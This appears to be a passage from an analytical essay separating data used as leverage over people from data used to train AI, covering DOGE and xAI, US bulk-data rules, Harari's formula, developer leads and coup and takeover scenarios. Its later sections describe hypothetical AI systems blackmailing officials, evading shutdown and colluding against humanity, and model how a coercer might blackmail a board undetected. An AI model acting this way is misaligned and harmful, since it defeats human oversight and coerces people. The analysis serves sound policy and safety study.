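In *DOGE threat*, the political scientist Allison Stanger argues that Musk's company xAI could gain enormous power from the federal databases that DOGE had opened. Her argument has four steps.

| Step | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| DOGE staff could pass federal records to Musk's companies | Either kind |
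| Training on those records would put xAI far ahead of its competitors | Capability data |
| Its models would predict the effects of policies so well that industries and cities would come to depend on them | Capability data |
| The company could influence how people behave, including how they vote | Leverage data about a population |

Stanger's evidence for the first step is that some DOGE staff also worked for Musk's companies. She also notes that xAI's chatbot, Grok, gave no clear denial of having used the data, but this is not evidence, because a model's answers generally can't establish what its developer trained it on. She reports that the White House press secretary denied that anyone was using the data to train Musk's models.

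Outsiders still can't check that denial properly. The Washington Post's *Agencies won’t hand over records for investigation into how DOGE accessed data*, published about a year after Musk left the government, reports that federal agencies were obstructing an inquiry by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) describes a spike in data leaving the National Labor Relations Board. The data may have included companies' secrets and information about unions, but the account doesn't show that it went to xAI.

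Careless handling of data would make some of the dangers worse and others less likely. CyberScoop reports a whistleblower's claim about a file of personal information that DOGE uploaded at the Social Security Administration. An internal assessment put the chance of a breach with a "catastrophic adverse effect" at 35% to 65%. A breach would give criminals and foreign governments leverage over the people in the file. It would also let xAI's competitors obtain the same records, reducing any lead xAI had gained from them.

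The second step is true for some products. Stanger is right that federal records cover whole populations for decades, including people who never go online, and are not available on the web. They would be excellent for training a program to forecast hospital costs. But most of them are tables of payments, dates and codes, which would do little to improve a general model's writing, programming or mathematics. They seem unlikely to give xAI the "almost insurmountable advantage" that Stanger expects in next-generation AI.

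The third step assumes that a model trained on records of what happened can predict what would happen under a different policy. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to severely ill patients, so that severe cases make up 80% of treated patients but only 20% of untreated patients. Among severe cases, 60% survive with the drug and 50% without it. Among mild cases, 95% survive with it and 90% without it. Overall, 67% of treated patients survive, compared with 82% of untreated patients. The drug improves survival in both severe and mild cases, but a model trained only on treatments and deaths would predict that patients do better without it. Analysts can correct for this if the records show how ill each patient was, but adding more patients without that information would not help.

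The argument changes from one kind of data to the other between the third step and the fourth. Forecasting how a policy will affect hospital admissions is a different task from changing how someone votes. To swing an election, a company would have to know which voters it could persuade, be able to reach them, and have a persuasive message. Federal records might help it identify those voters. xAI can already reach voters through X, the social network it owns. In the largest experiments, using facts about the listener in AI messages added less than half a percentage point to their persuasive effect.

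Stanger argues that the danger would remain "even with personal identifiers removed". This is true of population forecasts, but not of blackmail or most ways of targeting individuals. Her conclusion would be better supported if she dropped the claim about better models and argued that anyone with these records could aim political messages at the right places, using whatever model was available.

*DOGE Has the Keys to Sensitive Data That Could Help Elon Musk*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Butler, O'Connell and colleagues, found that DOGE had gained the power to view trade secrets of Musk's competitors and other sensitive records in at least seven major departments or agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau held the algorithms and business strategies of payment apps at a time when Musk wanted to add payments to X. NASA staff filled in a spreadsheet for DOGE explaining why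 the agency should keep, shrink or cancel each of about 13,000 contracts and grants. The General Services Administration's databases showed who had bid for government work and at what price. Labor Department files included the names of workers who had reported safety problems in confidence.

The reporters found no evidence that DOGE had viewed or misused this data to help Musk's businesses, and a White House spokesman told them the administration would follow all relevant laws and ethics rules. But if the records did reach one of his companies, it could profit from them without training any AI. A rocket company that knew a rival's last bid could undercut the next one, just as the software supplier profited from knowing the ministry's limit. Such records are leverage data about organisations, and they give a commercial advantage in a few industries rather than a hold over society.

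It would also lose value with time. A former contracting officer told the reporters that the NASA spreadsheet would be useful for "many years", though less so as the agency's needs changed. *The Independent* changed this to "decades" in the headline of its story on the investigation (Dodds, *DOGE got access to millions of government records*).

### American law on bulk personal data

The order that Biden signed in 2024 lists blackmail, espionage, influence operations, cyberattacks and the intimidation of activists, journalists and dissidents as ways hostile countries could use Americans' data. It also warns that these countries could use the data to train better AI, "thereby improving their ability to exploit the underlying data".

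This argument links the two deliberately, but the link is only as strong as the claim that the data improves the AI. Training on the right kind of records could greatly improve a program that does one narrow job, such as matching the same person across several databases, but it would hardly improve a general language model. Openly available models can already search files and put names to anonymous text, so a foreign service could exploit American records without having trained on any. The Department of Justice relies mostly on this simpler point in its introduction to the 2025 rule, where it writes that AI "amplifies the threat" from access to the data.

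The rule itself is clearly designed to limit foreign leverage over people. It restricts sales and other commercial deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to sensitive data about Americans. The thresholds below apply over any 12 months and come from the government's online text of the rule, *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (eCFR, 2025).

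| Kind of data | Smallest amount covered |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as proteins | More than 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise locations | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health records | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial records | More than 10,000 people |
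| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | More than 100,000 people |
| Locations inside listed government sites | Any amount |
| Personal data marketed as being about government staff | Any amount |

These amounts are far too small to matter for a general model. If each person's financial records came to 1,000 tokens, 10,000 people would supply 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of a 15-trillion-token collection. But they are enough to study a population, which takes only a small sample, and to find individuals to target. The thresholds are set in numbers of people rather than gigabytes, and are lowest for genomes, which reveal a lot about each person and can't be changed.

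The last two rows of the table apply only to leverage, because one phone's movements or one official's bank statement would not improve any AI model.

The rule has gaps that matter for leverage. A broker's records count as data about government staff only if someone markets them that way. A foreign buyer who already knew an official's name could apparently buy that person's bank records in a small batch, as long as nobody mentioned the job. The rule also stops treating ordinary staff as government-linked two years after they leave, though former senior officials stay covered. Many facts in such records stay useful for decades, as the stolen security-clearance files showed.

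As a control on AI development, the rule has much larger gaps. One of its examples prohibits a car company from selling American drivers' locations to its parent in a hostile country "to help develop artificial intelligence technology", but the sale would be just as illegal if the parent wanted the data for advertising. The rule's definition of sensitive personal data excludes lawfully public data, along with trade secrets and other information that doesn't relate to individuals. These exclusions cover most of what an AI developer would want, including web text, computer code, worked mathematical solutions and factory sensor readings, though other laws may restrict some of this data. The rule is a sensible response to blackmail and espionage, but its existence doesn't show that personal data is important in the competition to build better AI.

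### Harari's formula for hacking humans

The historian Yuval Noah Harari put his warning in the form of an equation, in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2020:

B × C × D = AHH

In Yuval Noah Harari's formula B × C × D = AHH, biological knowledge multiplied by computing power and data gives the "ability to hack humans". By this he meant understanding people better than they understand themselves, and so being able to predict and manipulate them. He asked his audience to imagine a foreign power that knew the whole medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in a country, and wondered whether that country would still be independent or would have become a "data colony".

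This argument uses the letter D for two different things, data about many people and data about a particular target. Biological knowledge and a model's skill at predicting how people respond both come from studying large numbers of people, whose names don't matter. Manipulating a particular judge also requires facts about that judge. A large amount of either kind of data can't make up for having none of the other.

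Harari is right about genetics, where each ingredient multiplies the value of the others. An intelligence service that had only the official's genome could not tell what it meant. Once researchers have compared many thousands of genomes with medical records, the same genome may show that the official has a high risk of early dementia.

Most ways of influencing people don't work like this. If the terms multiplied, an AI system with no file on someone would have no power over them, but language models in the persuasion experiments changed participants' opinions without files on them. Blackmail needs a file but little else. A service with a photograph of the official taking a bribe can use it without understanding the official's brain, and could have done so in 1950. Multiplication also implies that doubling the data doubles the power, but extra data usually brings diminishing returns.

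The "data colony" depends almost entirely on blackmail, so it has all of blackmail's problems, and targeting a whole country's elite makes exposure more likely. Suppose a foreign power approached 200 politicians, judges and journalists, and each had only a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them did would be 0.98 to the power of 200, or less than 2%. After the first report, the others would have reason to come forward too. A power that used its files on only a few people, or only to predict what people would do, would be much harder to detect, but it would fall well short of running the country.

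Harari probably meant the equation as a slogan, not as something to calculate with. It is a fair warning that companies and governments may learn to predict people in ways those people can't detect, but it doesn't show that whoever has the most data will have the most control.

### Why the confusion is easy

One reason these arguments treat the two as one is that "data" can mean either a list of an official's debts or trillions of tokens of web text. People who say that "data is power" can be right about each kind for unrelated reasons, then combine those reasons into a claim that isn't true of either kind.

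The same files can also serve both purposes. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes a public dataset of millions of photographs of 100,000 "celebrities", many of them journalists. Microsoft withdrew the dataset after it emerged that several makers of surveillance technology had used it. The photographs could train a program to recognise any face and could help someone identify those journalists.

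The same organisation also often holds both kinds of data. The Chinese state keeps files on its citizens and promotes its AI industry. Musk led DOGE and owned an AI company. When one holder has both files on people and a good model, people naturally assume the files produced the model, even if it came from public text and many chips.

People also tend to measure data by volume, which hides what it can be used for. Chatham House criticises an index that grades governments' readiness for AI partly by how much data they publish and how many of their people use mobile phones. According to the U.S.-China Commission's staff, China's data agency reported in 2025 that the country had built more than 500 petabytes of high-quality datasets. The text in a 15-trillion-token collection takes up about 60 terabytes, so China's total is more than 8,000 times as large. Most of it must be video, images and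 machine readings, and nobody could tell from the total whether it would improve a language model, a robot or a police database.

*Musk's DOGE and the Data Rush*, an essay that Reid labels as speculation, estimates that American surveillance programmes have collected several petabytes, and suggests that Musk wanted the archive because its slang, dialects and "noisy" conversations would improve xAI's models. A developer can find slang on any forum, although the archive's size makes the idea sound reasonable, since even one petabyte would be about 17 times the size of the text collection. Recordings of politicians' private calls would be much more useful as leverage over those politicians than for teaching a chatbot informal speech.

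Treating the two kinds of data as one also helps people who want fewer limits on data collection. If surveillance records were essential for AI, privacy laws would weaken a country against its rivals. Sacks warned in 2019 that the myth of China's data advantage was helping opponents of privacy regulation in the United States. Chatham House cites a think tank's 2021 argument that Congress should not let privacy law limit data collection for AI. Separating the two uses makes this argument much weaker, since a country can protect its citizens' bank records without depriving developers of the data they most need.

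### When it pays to hold both

Someone could accept all these criticisms and still defend the four arguments, because an organisation with both leverage data and capability data may be far more powerful than two organisations with one each. Emily Goldman and Robert Grossman make a military version of this case in *From Data to Victory* (2026). They argue that armed forces should aim for "analytic superiority", which means being better at collecting data, building models from it and putting those models to use, instead of racing merely to deploy AI. A navy's sonar recordings, for example, could train a program to recognise submarines and also show where a particular submarine was last week.

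Schneier gives the clearest reason to expect a gain outside the military. He points out in Malwarebytes' *In conversation* that spying has always depended on human labour, and that AI is about to remove that limit. Suppose the intelligence service had stolen 10,000 archives as long as the official's. An analyst reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each one, or 250 years of full-time work for all of them. If a model could read a million tokens for $2, reading them all would cost $20,000. Files that nobody had time to read would become valuable.

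This shows that files are worth more to someone who has a capable model, but not that they are worth much more to someone who has the best model. Suppose a model that anyone can rent finds a usable secret in 500 of the archives, and a leading company's unreleased model finds one in 550. The service gains 500 secrets from having a model at all, and only 50 more from having the best one. A rival with the best model but no archives would find none of these secrets. In this case, nearly all of the service's advantage over its rivals comes from being the only one with the files.

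Combining files with a model gives a much bigger advantage when the holder can train the model on exclusive data that matches what it wants to do with the files. In the earlier recruitment example, an acceptance was worth 50 to the service and a report was worth −10, and too few officials would accept to make random approaches worthwhile. Now suppose the service trains a model on records of many past approaches, including who accepted, and uses it to find a group in the stolen files in which 30% would accept. Each approach to that group is worth 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 10, or 8, on average. The service needs the files to have people to assess, and the model to work out which of them to approach.

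The defence works in that example because a rival could not easily obtain either part. Real services may not have enough recorded approaches to train such a model, since they make few and keep many secret even from their own staff. Facial recognition in China meets the condition more easily, because the police have huge amounts of video and want the software to do almost exactly what the video trains it to do.

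The defence gives less support to the original arguments. Chinese surveillance files would add little to a general model, so the fact that the Chinese state has both doesn't make Lee's conclusion more likely. The defence supports Stanger's argument more, though not in the way she suggests. If xAI had the federal records, it could put competitors' bids and regulators' files into a model's context and ask what they revealed, without training on them. But any company with the same records could do that with a rented model, so the government would reduce the danger most by keeping the records out of private hands, whoever had the best AI.

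## Which kind could give a strategic advantage, and over whom

Keeping those records out of private hands would matter a great deal in a struggle for control of one government, much less in a race between AI developers, and even less in an attempt to dominate the world. Leverage data works only on the people and organisations it describes, so its value depends on whether they can deliver what the holder wants. Capability data produces a model that could be useful against anyone, but it gives an advantage only if rivals can't build a similar one.

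### Coercing a majority of nine people

Suppose a foreign power wants a favourable ruling from a nine-member board, such as a court or a regulator, and has a damaging file on every member. It needs five votes. If each member independently yields with probability p, the probability that at least five yield is

P = Σ C(9, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(9 − k), summed from k = 5 to k = 9

Here k is the number of members who yield, and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from nine. The chance of success is about 10% if p is 0.3 and about 73% if p is 0.6. Files good enough to double each member's chance of yielding from 0.3 to 0.6 would make success about seven times as likely.

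Members can also report the attempt. If each of the nine has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. To succeed in secret, the foreign power needs at least five members to yield and the rest to refuse without reporting it. It would do better to approach members one at a time and stop once five had yielded, because every extra approach risks a report.

| What the foreign power needs | Chance of success if each person yields with probability 0.3 (%) | Chance of success if each person yields with probability 0.6 (%) |
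|---|---|---|
| Five of nine members, ignoring reports | 10 | 73 |
| Five of nine, approached together, with no report | 3 | 13 |
| Five of nine, approached one at a time, with no report before the fifth yields | 4 | 23 |
| One person who can decide alone | 30 | 60 |

If nobody ever reported anything, a board whose members each yielded with probability 0.6 would be easier to coerce than a single decision-maker, because the foreign power could still succeed if four members refused. The risk of a report makes the board harder to coerce, so a board is safer partly because it has more potential witnesses.

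Members of a real board talk to each other and fear the same things, so their choices are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that half the time a climate of fear raises each member's chance of yielding to 0.6, and the rest of the time nobody yields. The average chance is still 0.3, but the chance that a majority yields rises from 10% to 37%. Correlated choices hurt a coercer who would otherwise expect to win. If each member's chance of yielding is 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half, the average is 0.6, but the chance that a majority yields falls from 73% to 55%.

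Reports may also come in clusters. If half of all boards had only members who would never report, and each member of the other boards had a 40% chance of reporting, the chance that nobody on a given board reported would be about 50% instead of 13%. But one public report could lead members who had already yielded to come forward, and the foreign power would then lose votes it thought it had.

If four members already favour the ruling, the foreign power needs only one more vote, and good files would help it choose whom to coerce. If the files identified five members who would each yield with probability 0.9, approaching only those five would succeed 59% of the time. Leverage data is most powerful when a few identifiable people will soon make one important decision.

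Running an institution for years is much harder. In the earlier example, a hold on one official had a 55% chance of lasting a year, given the risks of discovery, resignation and leaks. Five independent holds of that kind would have only a 5% chance of all lasting a year. A coercer could still do lasting damage by forcing one irreversible decision, such as the release of a secret or the sale of a port.

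### Whose cooperation a seizure of power needs

Even someone who wins a vote needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to carry out their orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this need for cooperation has long been a check on people who try to seize power. AI systems that could do the same work might remove that check. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three dangers: leaders could deploy AI that is loyal to them personally, someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, or a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

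In their account, the plotters need capable AI more than they need files on people. AI reduces the number of people who have to cooperate, while leverage raises the chance that each of them will. Suppose a coup needs five particular people, each with an independent 30% chance of cooperating. The chance that all five cooperate is 0.24%. Leverage that doubled each person's chance would raise this to 7.8%. If AI systems replaced three of the five, and the plotters had no leverage over the other two, the chance would be 9%. If they also had that leverage over the other two, it would be 36%.

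The people AI can't replace then become the most valuable targets for blackmail. They might include the head of an AI company, the engineer who can change a model's instructions, and the officer who authorises a military system. A state that wanted to prevent a coup would have reason to protect those few people and stop any of them from acting alone.

The argument depends on governments giving AI systems control over weapons and administration, or on plotters being able to take that control. If soldiers must still load the weapons and officials must release the money, plotters need many people however capable the AI is.

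In some takeover scenarios, an AI system relies heavily on intelligence-gathering and blackmail to seek power for itself. For example, it might take over commercial satellites and search their images for a mansion or yacht that an official couldn't have bought on their salary. It could then threaten the official, or make trades based on what the images showed about companies. This would be an unusual way to collect leverage data, but the threats would have the same weaknesses as other blackmail, and a satellite image of a yacht wouldn't prove who paid for it.

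### What explains the leads between AI developers

An AI developer has to stay ahead of companies trying to build the same thing, and these leads have been fairly short. Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. It also estimates that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones.

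If exclusive data explained these gaps, some developers should get consistently better results than others from the same computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They modelled each score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as the result of training compute, release period, developer, and model-specific factors. The developer's share reflects private datasets, but also engineering skill and unpublished methods.

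After a correction for guessing, the best model from the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best from the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. The table shows how much each source contributed to the improvement, measured in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones).

| Source of the difference | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
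| Progress shared across the industry | +0.7 |
| Advantages specific to the developer | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

GPT-4.5 would have scored about 80% without the developer-specific gain, and about 23%, worse than Llama 2, without the extra compute. Exclusive data can explain only part of the small developer-specific gain, unless it also affected the other rows.

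Data may have given some AI companies an advantage. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a company that trains on more text is recorded as using more compute. Their method can detect unusually good data, but it can't separate the effect of more data from that of more computing power. They also had to rely on outside estimates for many proprietary models, and they left out reasoning models, which have since become standard.

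Developer-specific advantages mattered much more for small models. Some developers needed up to an estimated 61 times less compute than others to reach the same score. A company with good private data might therefore sell a cheaper model than its rivals even if it couldn't build a better one.

Better data has contributed a great deal to AI progress. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, researchers trained small models using different combinations of model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale they tried, newer text collections reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be improvement in data quality.

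However, all the text collections in that experiment were public, and most were different selections from the same web archive. The gains came largely from better filtering of pages that any developer could download. Data can therefore explain much of the progress in AI without explaining why one company is ahead of another. These gains may also be smaller for the leading models. Dwarkesh Podcast suggests that large models can learn from a lot of mediocre text that would waste a small model's capacity.

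Computing power is more likely than data to give a company an exclusive advantage because a chip, unlike a dataset, can't train two companies' models at once. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The essay considers whether companies with a tenth of the compute could keep up by inventing better methods, copying them, or distilling stronger models. It concludes, with little confidence in the exact figure, that distillation might cut the compute they need several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

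The time lags suggest that followers make up part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. At that rate, a company takes about 20 months to grow tenfold. If only compute mattered, followers with a tenth of the compute should be about 20 months behind, but Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. The comparison is rough, because the Chinese companies with the best models may not be the ones with a tenth of the compute.

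### Trillions of tokens from one coding tool

The sale of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, is close to a test of whether exclusive data can produce a lead. In July 2026, Musk's xAI, by then part of his company SpaceX, released Grok 4.5. *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* (So, 2026) reports that the model's training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data". Even two trillion tokens would be more than an eighth of the 15-trillion-token collection in the scaling-law example, and records of programmers at work are probably far more useful for coding than average web text.

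Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Musk described Grok 4.5 as "Opus-class", a reference to Anthropic's Claude Opus models, and that the company's own chart showed it beating Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. In August, Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on an index of AI agent tasks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026).

But the score was only a tie, and Anthropic reached it without owning Cursor. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that on the day SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind competitors. The data may well have helped SpaceX catch up in one field, but nobody outside the company can tell how much, because it could also have changed its methods and computing power between models.

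Cursor's history casts doubt on the idea that usage data protects a leader. Bratton reports in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that companies moved en masse to Anthropic's Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, often weakening the positions of Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Both already had many users whose work they could learn from. Customers choose tools for many reasons, but if usage data gave a lasting lead, these products should have been harder to displace.

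Claude Code's success could now give Anthropic the same kind of advantage. *The Salience of Data*, from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, argues that data from Anthropic's coding users can further improve its models, but adds that this advantage was less than a year old and that OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, was gaining ground.

A stronger case for exclusive data may come from work that leaves little trace on the public web. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects developers of open models to struggle as the leading companies move into fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where useful data is more private than computer code. But in the market he describes, exclusivity gives the leaders only a head start. The leading American companies pay huge sums for new datasets and *environments* (simulated tasks that a model can practise on), and their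 followers buy them later at a steep discount.

By late 2026, no exclusive dataset had clearly given one developer of general models a lasting lead over the others. Compute explains more of the gaps between developers, and methods explain some of the rest. A private dataset could still have mattered in ways outsiders can't see, since developers publish little about their training data.

### Information about a rival developer

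Developers can also use leverage data against each other. After Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, other AI developers took business elsewhere. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that they wanted to keep Meta from seeing which data they demanded most. A supplier's orders might show that a competitor was about to enter a new field, so Meta could have responded before the competitor released anything.

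This kind of information soon loses its value, since the release of the new model reveals most of it. Stealing the model itself would be worth far more. A company seven months behind could catch up with the victim in a day, but the theft wouldn't put it ahead. It would also need enough chips to run the model, and it would start to fall behind again if it couldn't match the victim's research.

### From a better model to world domination

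People who argue that AI could lead to world domination usually start with its abilities and assume it could use them to obtain everything else. Bostrom imagines an AI system with "cognitive superpowers", which would let it improve itself, break into computers, manipulate people, get rich and design weapons. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that superhuman ability isn't necessary if there are enough AI systems of roughly human ability.

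Karnofsky's argument rests on the fact that training a model costs much more than running it. Using an earlier forecast of the cost of human-level AI, he calculates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and research how to run more copies on the same hardware. They would also need a place where they couldn't be shut down, and he suggests they could recruit people to rent property and servers for them.

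In his scenario, blackmail is one way to recruit those people, along with deception and honest promises of better treatment later. If blackmail failed, the AI systems could offer money instead. But if the systems lacked ability, secrets about a few thousand people wouldn't let them run a war or an economy, so leverage data is useful to this kind of takeover but could hardly be its main cause.

The nine-person model gives another reason to doubt that anyone could dominate the world through leverage alone. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and coercing a majority of their governments wouldn't be enough if any of the others could still resist. If a coercer had a 60% chance of controlling each government, independently of the rest, its chance of controlling all nine would be only 1%. Even at 90% each, the chance would be 39%, and the coercer would then have to keep control of them all.

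Sceptics of AI takeover object that ability doesn't turn into power so quickly. Developing a weapon takes experiments, materials and factories as well as intelligence. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years from initial design to large-scale production. If AI made such a project ten times as fast, it would still take 18 months. That is more than twice the average seven-month lag of Chinese models, so a rival could have similar AI long before the weapon was ready. The sceptics also argue that people adapt, and that governments that noticed an AI system gathering money and followers could freeze its accounts, cut off its supplies or use their own AI against it.

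This objection is strongest against plans that require new hardware. A developer or an AI system might instead break into the computers that run existing weapons, power grids and banks, which Karnofsky lists as one route to victory. Software can spread in hours, although defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws. A lead could also grow if the best models speed up AI research itself, a "wildcard" that Epoch AI says makes its forecast even less certain. If a leader seven months ahead tripled its research speed, it would make 21 months of progress at the old pace while its rival caught up to the leader's earlier position.

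Rivalry between developers protects people only if the developers' AI systems don't cooperate against humanity. In Karnofsky's scenario, systems from many companies do cooperate in this way, so the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. It would then make little difference which company had the best private dataset.

Both sides of this argument are about the effects of very capable AI, whatever made it capable. Developers would need enormous amounts of capability data to build such a system, but they all start with much the same public text. If anyone gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI, it would more likely come from chips, methods or a head start in automated research than from data nobody else had.

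### What would weaken each advantage

An institution can weaken leverage without recovering any stolen files. If better protection for people who report threats raised each board member's chance of reporting from 20% to 40%, the chance that all nine stayed silent would fall from 13% to 1%. Leniency towards those who confess and a requirement for several signatures would also help, as in the official's case. A government could also frequently replace the people who approve its most dangerous decisions, so that files on them go out of date.

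An advantage from capability shrinks when others have comparable AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful systems among independent institutions, so that a legislature or court doesn't have weaker tools than the executive it is meant to check. They also recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and making rules against using AI to help with a coup. Distillation and chip purchases can narrow one country's lead over another, while export controls can preserve it.

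Sharing AI more widely can make leverage data more dangerous. A better model lets anyone who holds stolen files read them faster and choose targets more carefully. A model with downloadable weights gives the same ability to people no company would accept as customers. A country that spreads capable AI to prevent one developer from dominating therefore has more reason to protect its personnel records.
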